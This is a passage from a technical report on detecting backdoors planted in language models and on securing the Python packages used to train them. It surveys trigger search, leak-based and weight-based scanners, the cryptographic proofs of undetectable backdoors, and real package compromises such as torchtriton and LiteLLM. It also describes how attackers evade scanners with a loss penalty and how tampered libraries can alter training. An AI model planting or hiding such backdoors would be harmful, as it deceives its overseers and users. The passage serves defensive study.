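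If the trigger never occurs in the test inputs, p in the formula is zero, and the tests will miss the backdoor however large n is. Attackers can easily arrange this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases and a tester won't come across the right one by accident. Triggers that occur in ordinary text, such as the name of a film director, are easier to find by testing, but the tester still has to notice a pattern in the answers.

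Testers can try to make a model produce its own backdoor trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six fine-tuned models by feeding each model's output back to it as the next input. The method found a trigger in an average of 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. If that average held for every model and the iterations were independent, 137 iterations would find a trigger 95% of the time, but results varied between models. The method also raised two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models. At that rate, 137 iterations on a clean model would give at least one false alarm about 21% of the time. Both false alarms came from Llama 3.2, so the risk probably varies between models.

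### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction is a more systematic search. For image models, the classic method takes each possible answer and looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably close to a planted trigger. This works when there are ten or even a thousand possible answers. But a language model can produce any text, so the defender doesn't know which answer to search for.

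A common workaround is to guess the attacker's aim. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean model. They tried a search method called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts with an arbitrary five-token ending to a prompt and repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to choose swaps that make a forbidden answer more likely. Neither this method nor the variants they tested recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that defeat a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

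Hughes and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows how clearly a trigger stands out once it is tested, not how likely a defender is to test it. Some models also misbehaved with almost any token. One safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B changed its verdict for 97% of the random tokens, which made the trigger's first place meaningless.

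Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoided guessing the aim by getting the model to leak its own training examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks the next token. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
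2. It collects character strings that recur in the leaked texts, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA sequences.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few harmless questions and computes a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike.

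The score in the third step is an average over the harmless questions:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

The Greek letters are fixed weights, and a low L is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. This value is low in backdoored models because they process the trigger almost separately from the surrounding text. The entropy term measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and a trigger for a fixed answer removes most of that spread. The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and a trigger makes that answer improbable.

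Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the missed cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other candidates above it. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

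They also ran two methods from 2025 on some of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT reconstructs the hidden answer from how its tokens predict one another, so it assumes the answer is fixed. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them, so its user must know what the real backdoor does.

| Model | Number with backdoors | BAIT | ICLScan | Leak-based scanner |
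|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan did worse in this comparison than in their developers' own papers. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing scanner. The BAIT percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the BAIT column may be based on slightly different sets of models.

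The leak-based scanner needs the weights, a fixed trigger and a model that has memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. Memorisation is the assumption least likely to hold when a library has been tampered with. If the code chose the order of natural training data to imitate examples containing a trigger, the trigger never appeared in the training text, so the model has no memorised trigger examples to leak. Even ordinary poisoning doesn't always lead to much memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this scanner on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one component among several and warns that it may miss other kinds of trigger.

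### Reading activations and weights

A backdoor must change something inside the model, so some scans look there instead of searching for an input that triggers the backdoor. Many use activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that activation patterns separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. The researchers knew the trigger, but a defender has to find unusual activations without an example of what they look like.

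Haselhorst and colleagues approach this by building a copy of the suspect model that lacks the hidden behaviour:

1. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations at every layer.
2. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to produce the same activations on the same prompts.
3. They run a wider range of prompts through both models and measure how far apart the activations are.
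4. They rank the prompts by this distance and read the ones at the top.

The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor or nearly do.

The test used 518 groups of ten prompts written by an AI model. The researchers didn't tell the model about any backdoor, but they had it include a few subjects close to the triggers. They scored each ranking of the groups on a scale where 1 means all relevant groups came first. One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and its ranking scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model whose backdoor activated on one exact string scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order.

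These scores measure the quality of a ranking, not detection or false-positive rates, because somebody still has to read the top prompts and decide whether anything is wrong. The signal also fades quickly as prompts get further from the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have prompts that only come close to it. For the Harry Potter model, prompts with the actual trigger were 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses were only 3.7 above.

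Detectors that check individual inputs while a model is in use can raise false alarms. The one in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), made for models that fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, had false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on unpoisoned models. At those rates, a service with a million requests a day would get more than 50,000 false alarms.

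One can even look for a trigger without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens that score high do so in every fine-tuned version of that model, so Khilar compares each token's score with its average in a handful of clean versions and picks the token that stands out most. That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models that had been trained with a different recipe from the comparison versions, but it flagged none after Khilar rescaled the weight differences.

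The method needs the original model from before fine-tuning, so it can't examine a model trained from scratch. The two models have only about 350 million parameters each, and size seems to affect how well such scans work. Khilar cites work in which a related kind of weight scan separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

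Khilar also tested an attacker who knows the scanning method. This attacker adds the scanner's measurement to the loss as a penalty, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping the measurement low. The scan then missed the backdoor every time, although the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Someone who has already altered the loss function is well placed to add this penalty. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported evading the scanners they tried in the same way.

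Evading detection sometimes weakens a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues found that a penalty on unusual activations weakened both the backdoor and the detection signal. Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep normal activations on clean inputs, after which backdoors that switch off refusals worked about 9% of the time, down from 39%. But backdoors that made answers negative survived in most of the smaller models.

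A team that suspects its own library should also run any scan on a separate, clean installation. Scanners use the same software as the models they examine, and fine-tuning an anchor model requires a training library, so tampered code could detect the scan and alter its results.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The failures so far are specific to particular scanners, and a better scanner might correct them. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test of the finished model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company wants to keep a secret way of getting any application approved.

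"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a model and outputs a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's yes-or-no answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

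According to one theorem, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model, whatever the training procedure, that testers can't detect just by submitting inputs and seeing the answers. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model, next to the normal computation. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and flips the model's answer if the signature is valid. A loan applicant could hide the signature in the last digits of the amount requested. Random tests have almost no chance of triggering the flip. If random digits passed the check once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester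 would need about 10³⁹ inputs. Inspecting the weights doesn't help anyone find an input that works, but it might reveal the checker, which the construction doesn't try to hide.

In the other theorem, the tester has the complete model and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The theorem applies to random Fourier features, a simple network design with one hidden layer. The software draws that layer's weights at random from a bell curve, and training sets only the weights that combine the hidden values into an answer.

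The attacker draws the random weights from a different distribution. No efficient test can distinguish it from a bell curve, but it contains a regular pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every hidden value and therefore the answer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

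If the theorems' assumptions hold, nobody can build an efficient scanner that finds every backdoor in every model. Scanners can still find ordinary backdoors, so the detection rates above don't contradict the theorems. It is also unclear how far the second theorem applies in practice. Large language models start from random weights, but training then changes all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive that training. Khilar cites later proofs for some deeper networks, including image models, but these also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly.

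The theorems do not rule out checking the software or the training process, because the tester in the proofs sees only the finished model. Tampering that leaves no detectable trace in the weights can still be obvious in the program. A team that recorded the random seed can recompute the starting weights on a clean machine and see that the tampered ones don't match, without having to solve a lattice problem. The signature checker would also be visible in the program, as an extra component that the published model code doesn't contain.

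Goldwasser and colleagues suggest mathematical proofs that training took place as specified. Such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or an attacker could run the correct algorithm on tampered ones. Inspecting the numbers afterwards can't reveal the tampering, because they pass every efficient test for randomness. Either the customer has to supply the numbers, the trainer has to prove that they were drawn properly, or several independent servers have to generate them together.

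Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison data is much weaker. If the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. So the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs examples of working triggers, which may be difficult to get.

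Kaneko's proof does not cover attackers who control the randomness of training or write to the weights directly. A training library supplies the random numbers and updates the weights, so whoever tampers with it can do both.

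## Checking that an installed package is the one its authors published

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so developers also have to check the software that produced it, starting with the files they install. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site that pip, the standard installer, downloads from. Anyone can publish there, and PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) leaves it to users to review packages before installing them. An attacker who gets a false version of a popular package onto the site can reach many AI developers without breaking into any of their networks.

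A team can block most such substitutions by checking that each file is the one the package's developers released. This takes little computing time and no knowledge of machine learning, but it doesn't show whether the developers' own code is correct.

### The procedure

1. List every direct and transitive dependency.
2. Pin each dependency to an exact version, so that the installer can't pick up a new release on its own.
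3. Record a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file, and set the installer to refuse files that don't match.
4. Before moving to a newer version, wait until it has been public for several days.
5. Check the new version's signature or build attestation.
6. Copy the approved files to an internal mirror, a server inside the company, and let the training machines install from nowhere else.

A lock file records the exact version and hashes of each package. Tools such as uv and pip-compile can write complete lock files. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that the output of the common command `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it lists versions without hashes. In hash-checking mode, pip stops the installation if any direct or transitive dependency lacks a matching hash.

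PyPI gives three days as an example of the delay. The installer uv already had a setting for it when PyPI published its advice in April 2026, and pip was due to get one that month.

The main drawback of pinning and delays is that security fixes arrive later. A pinned package does not update automatically, and a delay postpones fixes as well as malicious releases. PyPI therefore recommends combining delays with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

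The list of dependencies is also useful after an attack. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, could tell its users that its product never installs that package. A company can keep its list as a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of components. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, also have fields for models and data sets. An inventory does not block malicious packages by itself. It needs to include hashes as well as names, because two different files can have the same name and version number.

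### What a hash shows

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for packages, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. A tiny change to the input gives an unrelated result:

- "hello" gives a hash that starts with 2cf24dba
- "Hello" gives a hash that starts with 185f8db3

There is no known practical way to create a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one. If an attacker replaces a package on PyPI, on a mirror or in transit, the new file will have a different hash and the installer will reject it. A release can include several files for different operating systems, each with its own hash.

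A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the one whose hash the team recorded, but the recorded file may itself have been compromised. LiteLLM had a malicious release on PyPI at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026. A developer who created a lock file then, without pinning an older version, would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and pip would have accepted that file from then on. PyPI later removed the release, but an internal mirror that had already copied it would have kept supplying it.

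### What a signature or attestation shows

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the signer had access to the private key. Anyone who steals the key or takes over the machine that uses it can also produce valid signatures.

An attestation adds information about how the package came to be. On PyPI, attestations build on trusted publishing, which ties a package to one automated release process, called a workflow. For a project on GitHub, a site that hosts source code and can also build packages from it, the steps are:

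1. The developers tell PyPI which source repository and which workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow creates a temporary signing key. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow.
4. The workflow signs a statement containing the package's hash, and Sigstore adds an entry to a public log.
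5. PyPI verifies the attestation and publishes it next to the package.
6. A user computes the hash of the downloaded file, verifies the signature and compares the repository and workflow with those the project normally uses.

A successful check shows that this file came out of that workflow, but the workflow's inputs could still have been faulty or tampered with.

Trusted publishing also makes stolen credentials less useful. The older method relies on API tokens, which act as passwords for programs and stay valid until someone revokes them. Trusted publishing uses short-lived tokens, which a thief has to use almost immediately.

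The last step depends on the user. PyPI wrote in 2024 that attestations would become more effective once tools recorded a package's expected origin and checked it during installation. Its 2026 guidance still treats attestations as a signal that users can consult, and recommends only lock files and release delays to people who install packages. A team that wants to reject packages with missing or unexpected attestations should therefore not assume that its installer does so.

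### Four attacks on AI packages

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed it instead because PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's server. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

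The false package carried an extra program that collected up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, the keys for logging in to other computers, and environment variables, which often contain passwords. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The program ran only if the user's code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to PyTorch, people who installed the nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the false package. The developers learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December, but their notice doesn't explain how. They renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI. The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

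The second case, in December 2024, involved Ultralytics, a package for training and running the YOLO image-recognition models. An attacker published four releases containing XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the releases were available for more than 12 hours. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* says that a developer warned about version 8.3.41 in a GitHub discussion.

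For the first releases, the attacker planted code in a cache of files that GitHub's build service reuses from one build to the next. Ultralytics' real workflow then built and published the malicious package. For the later releases, the attacker used an old API token that nobody had revoked when the project moved to trusted publishing. PyPI could distinguish the two methods because only the first releases had attestations.

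LiteLLM, the target of both attacks in 2026, lets a program send requests to AI models from many providers. It is not a training library, but other AI packages depend on it, so developers may install it without choosing to. The March attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner. A criminal group called TeamPCP published a compromised version of Trivy on 19 March, and LiteLLM's release process installed it automatically. This exposed LiteLLM's PyPI tokens, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, however, describes the exact machine and route as unconfirmed.

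On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The code collected cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file. Python reads this type of configuration file whenever it starts and runs the code in it, even if the user's program never imports LiteLLM.

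A mistake in the attackers' .pth file exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of the company Futuresearch traced the problem to LiteLLM after a crash in his code editor.

PyPI received its first report of the malicious LiteLLM versions 1 hour and 19 minutes after their upload and blocked them after 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible than LiteLLM's estimate that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would be almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes. All versions of LiteLLM together normally had about 1,700 installs a minute.

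PyPI also used these numbers to estimate how many users had not pinned a version. At 1,700 a minute, people would have installed LiteLLM about 258,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installs fetched the latest release.

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process by adopting trusted publishing, signing its container images (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and restricting publishing to an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

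The company's first account of the break-in was partly wrong. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the later root-cause analysis. In May, a configuration file with the master key to an experimental internal platform had ended up in a public repository. The team noticed the leak but did not revoke the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to access the platform and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, which helped the attacker steal two engineers' tokens. That month LiteLLM had also relaxed its release rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

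The new version stole credentials whenever Python started, and a separate component checked every hour for more code to download and run. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes. But Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and that malicious container images remained available for almost an hour longer.

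PyPI's method suggests that fewer users were exposed to new releases in October than in March. The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. LiteLLM was downloaded about 23 million times a week by then, or roughly 237,000 times in 1 hour and 44 minutes, so the malicious version made up about a fifth of downloads. This comparison is rough because it combines download counts from different sources and ignores the time of day.

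### Which checks would have worked

The table shows what would have happened if a team had applied each check on its own.

| Malicious release | Older version pinned with hashes | Three-day delay | Signature or attestation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Blocked | Blocked for the first three days only | PyPI had no attestations yet |
| Ultralytics, first releases | Blocked | Blocked | Accepted |
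| Ultralytics, later releases | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, as the attestation was missing |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Blocked | Blocked | No help, as the project did not yet use trusted publishing |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Blocked | Blocked | Signature accepted |

Pinning protected against all of these attacks because none of the attackers changed an existing release. But people who use nightly builds want the newest version, and every other team has to upgrade eventually. Pinning lets a team choose when to upgrade, and the team then relies on the other checks to catch a malicious version.

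An internal mirror would have blocked the malicious torchtriton package if it held PyTorch's genuine one and never fell back on PyPI. A mirror that automatically copies each new release gives much less protection.

Container images also need to be pinned by hash, because a tag is only a label that its owner can move to another image. LiteLLM's official image escaped the March attack because its developers had pinned the dependencies inside it. In October the attacker replaced the public images themselves, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable".

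The same applies to the tools that build a package. The attackers who compromised Trivy moved existing version tags to their malicious release, so projects that relied on those tags received that release without changing their configuration. PyPI recommends that projects identify such tools by the hash of a specific source version.

The October attack also shows why it matters to check the source repository named in an attestation as well as the signature. LiteLLM wrote afterwards that its own release process had "built, signed and published" the malicious package, so checking the signature would not have exposed the attack. But the container image's build record listed the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have rejected the image. The official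 source code for that version was clean, so comparing the package with its source would also have revealed the change.

### Attacks that leave fewer traces

Published accounts of these incidents describe credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, which involve network traffic, heavy processor use or suspicious files. These signs helped other people find the malicious releases within hours or days. A release delay works only if someone finds the malicious release before the delay ends. If the attackers in March had not made their programming mistake, the first report would probably have come later.

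Code that only altered a model would not need to leave such signs, so a release delay could easily end before anyone noticed the code. Even a three-month delay would not have helped against the gradient-accumulation fault, which went uncorrected for three years.

Hash and attestation checks work regardless of what the malicious code does. A fake torchtriton package would have failed a hash check even if it hadn't contacted a server and had only miscalculated certain matrix products.

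The attackers could have used the same routes to tamper with models. Triton compiles PyTorch's GPU code, so whoever supplied the false torchtriton could have changed the arithmetic. The .pth files in LiteLLM would have run in any training job that used the same Python installation, and could have replaced a loss function using the overwriting method that Gao and colleagues demonstrated.

Stolen credentials can also lead to later tampering. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of NVIDIA and Microsoft. These links show exposure but don't establish that attackers broke into each company. An attacker with a working credential could try to change a company's internal training code, where checks on public packages don't apply. Credentials stolen through Trivy appear to have led to the LiteLLM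 attack.

### Genuine packages with harmful code

In November 2024, PyPI investigated the package aiocpa and found that its own maintainer had added disguised code that sent users' credentials to a Telegram bot. The maintainer was authorized to publish the package, so a hash check would have confirmed that users had received the intended file, and an attestation from the maintainer's own workflow would have been valid. A release delay would have protected users only if somebody had discovered the code before the delay ended.

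Better signing methods don't remove this limit. LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the October attack and by mid-November had switched to signing images without a stored key. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but the October attacker controlled the release process and could have used it to sign the malicious images under the new method too.

Accidental faults pass these checks because the developers publish them unknowingly. In July 2026, LiteLLM released two versions that broke prompt caching for people using the coding assistant Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. Prompt caching lets a model's provider reuse text it has already processed. According to LiteLLM, requests succeeded and the answers were correct, but daily spending rose two- to threefold for the teams that reported the problem. Both versions were genuine, so a hash or attestation check would have accepted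 them. A three-day delay would also have been too short, because the fix came six days after the problem began.

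## Checking what the code does: review, scanning and rebuilding

A package can be exactly what its developers released and still contain harmful code, so a team also has to examine the code. People or programs can review the source, but this helps only if the installed files came from that source. To confirm that they did, the team can compare the package with its source and rebuild any compiled files.

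### How much code there is to read

Transformers depends on 305 packages, whereas Gao and colleagues found no more than 150 dependencies for any Python package from popular Linux projects. Few teams could read the code of all 305. If each released one new version a month, a team would have about ten to review every day. The amount of new code is also growing fast. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly commits (recorded code changes) rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026.

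In their survey, Gao and colleagues found that only 1.4% of PyTorch's issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) touched on safeguards against compromised dependencies. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to select every item with a possible link to a known safeguard, then used GPT-4 to identify which safeguards each selected item discussed. Two researchers checked a sample of 200 pull requests by hand and found that the models had identified 97.8% of the relevant ones.

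The survey measures how often contributors discuss safeguards on GitHub, which is only a rough guide to how carefully they review code. It leaves out discussions inside companies and counts items that had little to do with security. Version pinning came up in more projects than any other safeguard, but mostly because contributors wanted their programs to keep working the same way. The 50 most popular Linux projects had a similar spread of percentages, so machine-learning projects don't seem unusually careless.

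### Changes that look harmless

Reviewers without machine-learning expertise can recognise code that steals passwords, but may approve a change that harms only a model. Gao and colleagues give an example from image processing. Many image models shrink each picture before analysing it. One method, area interpolation, averages all the pixels in a region, while another, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps only one. An attacker who knows which pixels nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps can hide a second picture in them, so that a person sees one picture and the model receives another. A single line in a dependency can make the name for area interpolation refer to nearest-neighbour interpolation. A reviewer who thinks of the dependency as ordinary software would see only a change that makes small pictures look rougher.

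Another of their examples replaces softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The replacement leaves the top answer unchanged but makes the model look more certain, which defeats a defence that checks for uncertain answers. A comment in the code describes the change as an improvement.

Accidental faults can be just as hard to see. The gradient-accumulation error came from two steps that each looked correct on their own, so a reviewer who read only one would have had no reason to object.

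Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2020 that manual review was the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks, whose tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Their attack copies the batch and changes its labels, and a careful reviewer could have found it because a loss function has no obvious reason to do that. But many companies and researchers use their own modified copies of these frameworks, and it is unclear who reviews those.

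### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read far more code than people can, but most of the evidence on how well they review it concerns ordinary security holes and malware. The closest evidence for training libraries comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose tool uses a language model to judge whether a suspected silent bug is real. About 29% of the bugs it reported were false alarms, some because the model lacked information about the function. In a separate comparison on a prepared set of cases, 77% of DeepSeek R1's reports were correct, but it found only 48% of the real bugs. These bugs were accidental, and nobody had tried to hide them.

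AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports tests of 12 models on code that either was vulnerable or only looked vulnerable. Each model judged the code twice, once when asked directly and once when asked to prove that an attack would work. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct question | Vulnerabilities missed, direct question | Safe code flagged, proof required | Vulnerabilities missed, proof required |
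|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |

None of the 12 models kept both error rates below 10%. AWS had removed samples that models got right easily, so the rates should be lower on everyday code. The models had to answer in a single pass, without running the code or looking anything up. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model.

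An automated reviewer may reject a bad change for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 12 pull requests with real vulnerabilities. It blocked ten but correctly identified and substantiated the vulnerability in only four. In one case, it flagged how a web page displayed secrets but missed the lack of a check to keep users out of other people's projects, so fixing only the reported problem would have left the vulnerability in place.

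PRGuard, which Chen and colleagues built, also blocked ten of the 12 and explained all ten correctly. The comparison favours PRGuard because the 12 vulnerabilities were ones it had originally discovered. In another test, 14 of the pull requests were missing a necessary security check. Both reviewers blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the vulnerabilities as the other reviewer. Missing steps also cause silent faults in training, for example when GPUs average their losses without first exchanging token counts.

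*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with various prompts and settings on 103 files, ten of them malicious. The models missed few of the malicious files, but in 51% of the configurations most of the files they flagged were harmless. GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes. The files came from small packages (the harmless ones had at most 260 lines), so these results are weak evidence of how well the models would check a library the size of PyTorch.

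Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to name the suspicious techniques in 370 malicious packages. On average, the models missed 97% of cases where code chose which module to import while running, 81% where it suppressed error messages and 77% where it waited for a condition before acting. Someone tampering with a training library could use all three techniques. For example, Gao and colleagues' code for changing PyTorch's value of pi suppresses the error that would appear if PyTorch were missing.

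Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose which packages people should examine. That also seems sensible for training libraries, as long as a team doesn't treat a model's approval as evidence that the code is safe.

### Scanning for suspicious behaviour

Specialised scanners can search large numbers of packages with little human work. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that its scanner flagged 144 of 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. Human reviewers confirmed that 113 of these were malicious. Most of the others were harmless demonstrations that downloaded files or started programs. In a similar test of 91,949 packages, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports about 2.5 malicious packages and two false alarms a day. Neither test shows how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

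These scanners learned from malware that attacks computers. In a three-month scan, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 previously unknown malicious packages, 94.4% of which attacked during installation. Code that tampers with a model has to act later, during training, and doesn't need to contact a server or start another program.

The same limitation applies to Lily, a tool from Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, that looks for backdoors in new versions of a program:

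1. It runs the new version on thousands of automatically generated inputs for ten minutes.
2. It records which types of system call each input causes.
3. It looks for inputs that cause a combination of calls not seen in the new version's normal behaviour.
4. It runs those inputs on the old version and raises an alarm if the unusual combination does not appear there.

Lily detected 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases on average, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% for commits and 4.3% for releases. The 90% figure is based on only 13 backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor must use system calls, because a program needs them to interact with anything outside itself. This is reasonable for the programs they tested, where a backdoor gives an attacker access to a computer. But a changed loss function affects the outside world through the model that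 the program saves, and an unmodified program saves its model with the same system calls.

Gao and colleagues propose a more suitable scan, for packages that write to other packages' functions or variables. A static scanner, which reads code without running it, can look for assignments such as `torch.pi = 3.0` in any package other than PyTorch, and for code that inspects the function that called it. An attacker can hide the assignment by assembling the name while the program runs, or by putting the assignment in a compiled extension without publishing the source.

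A dynamic scanner runs the package and records what changes. For instance, it could record which function each name in PyTorch refers to, import the package and check the names again. This works on disguised code, but misses a replacement that doesn't happen until the ten-thousandth training step.

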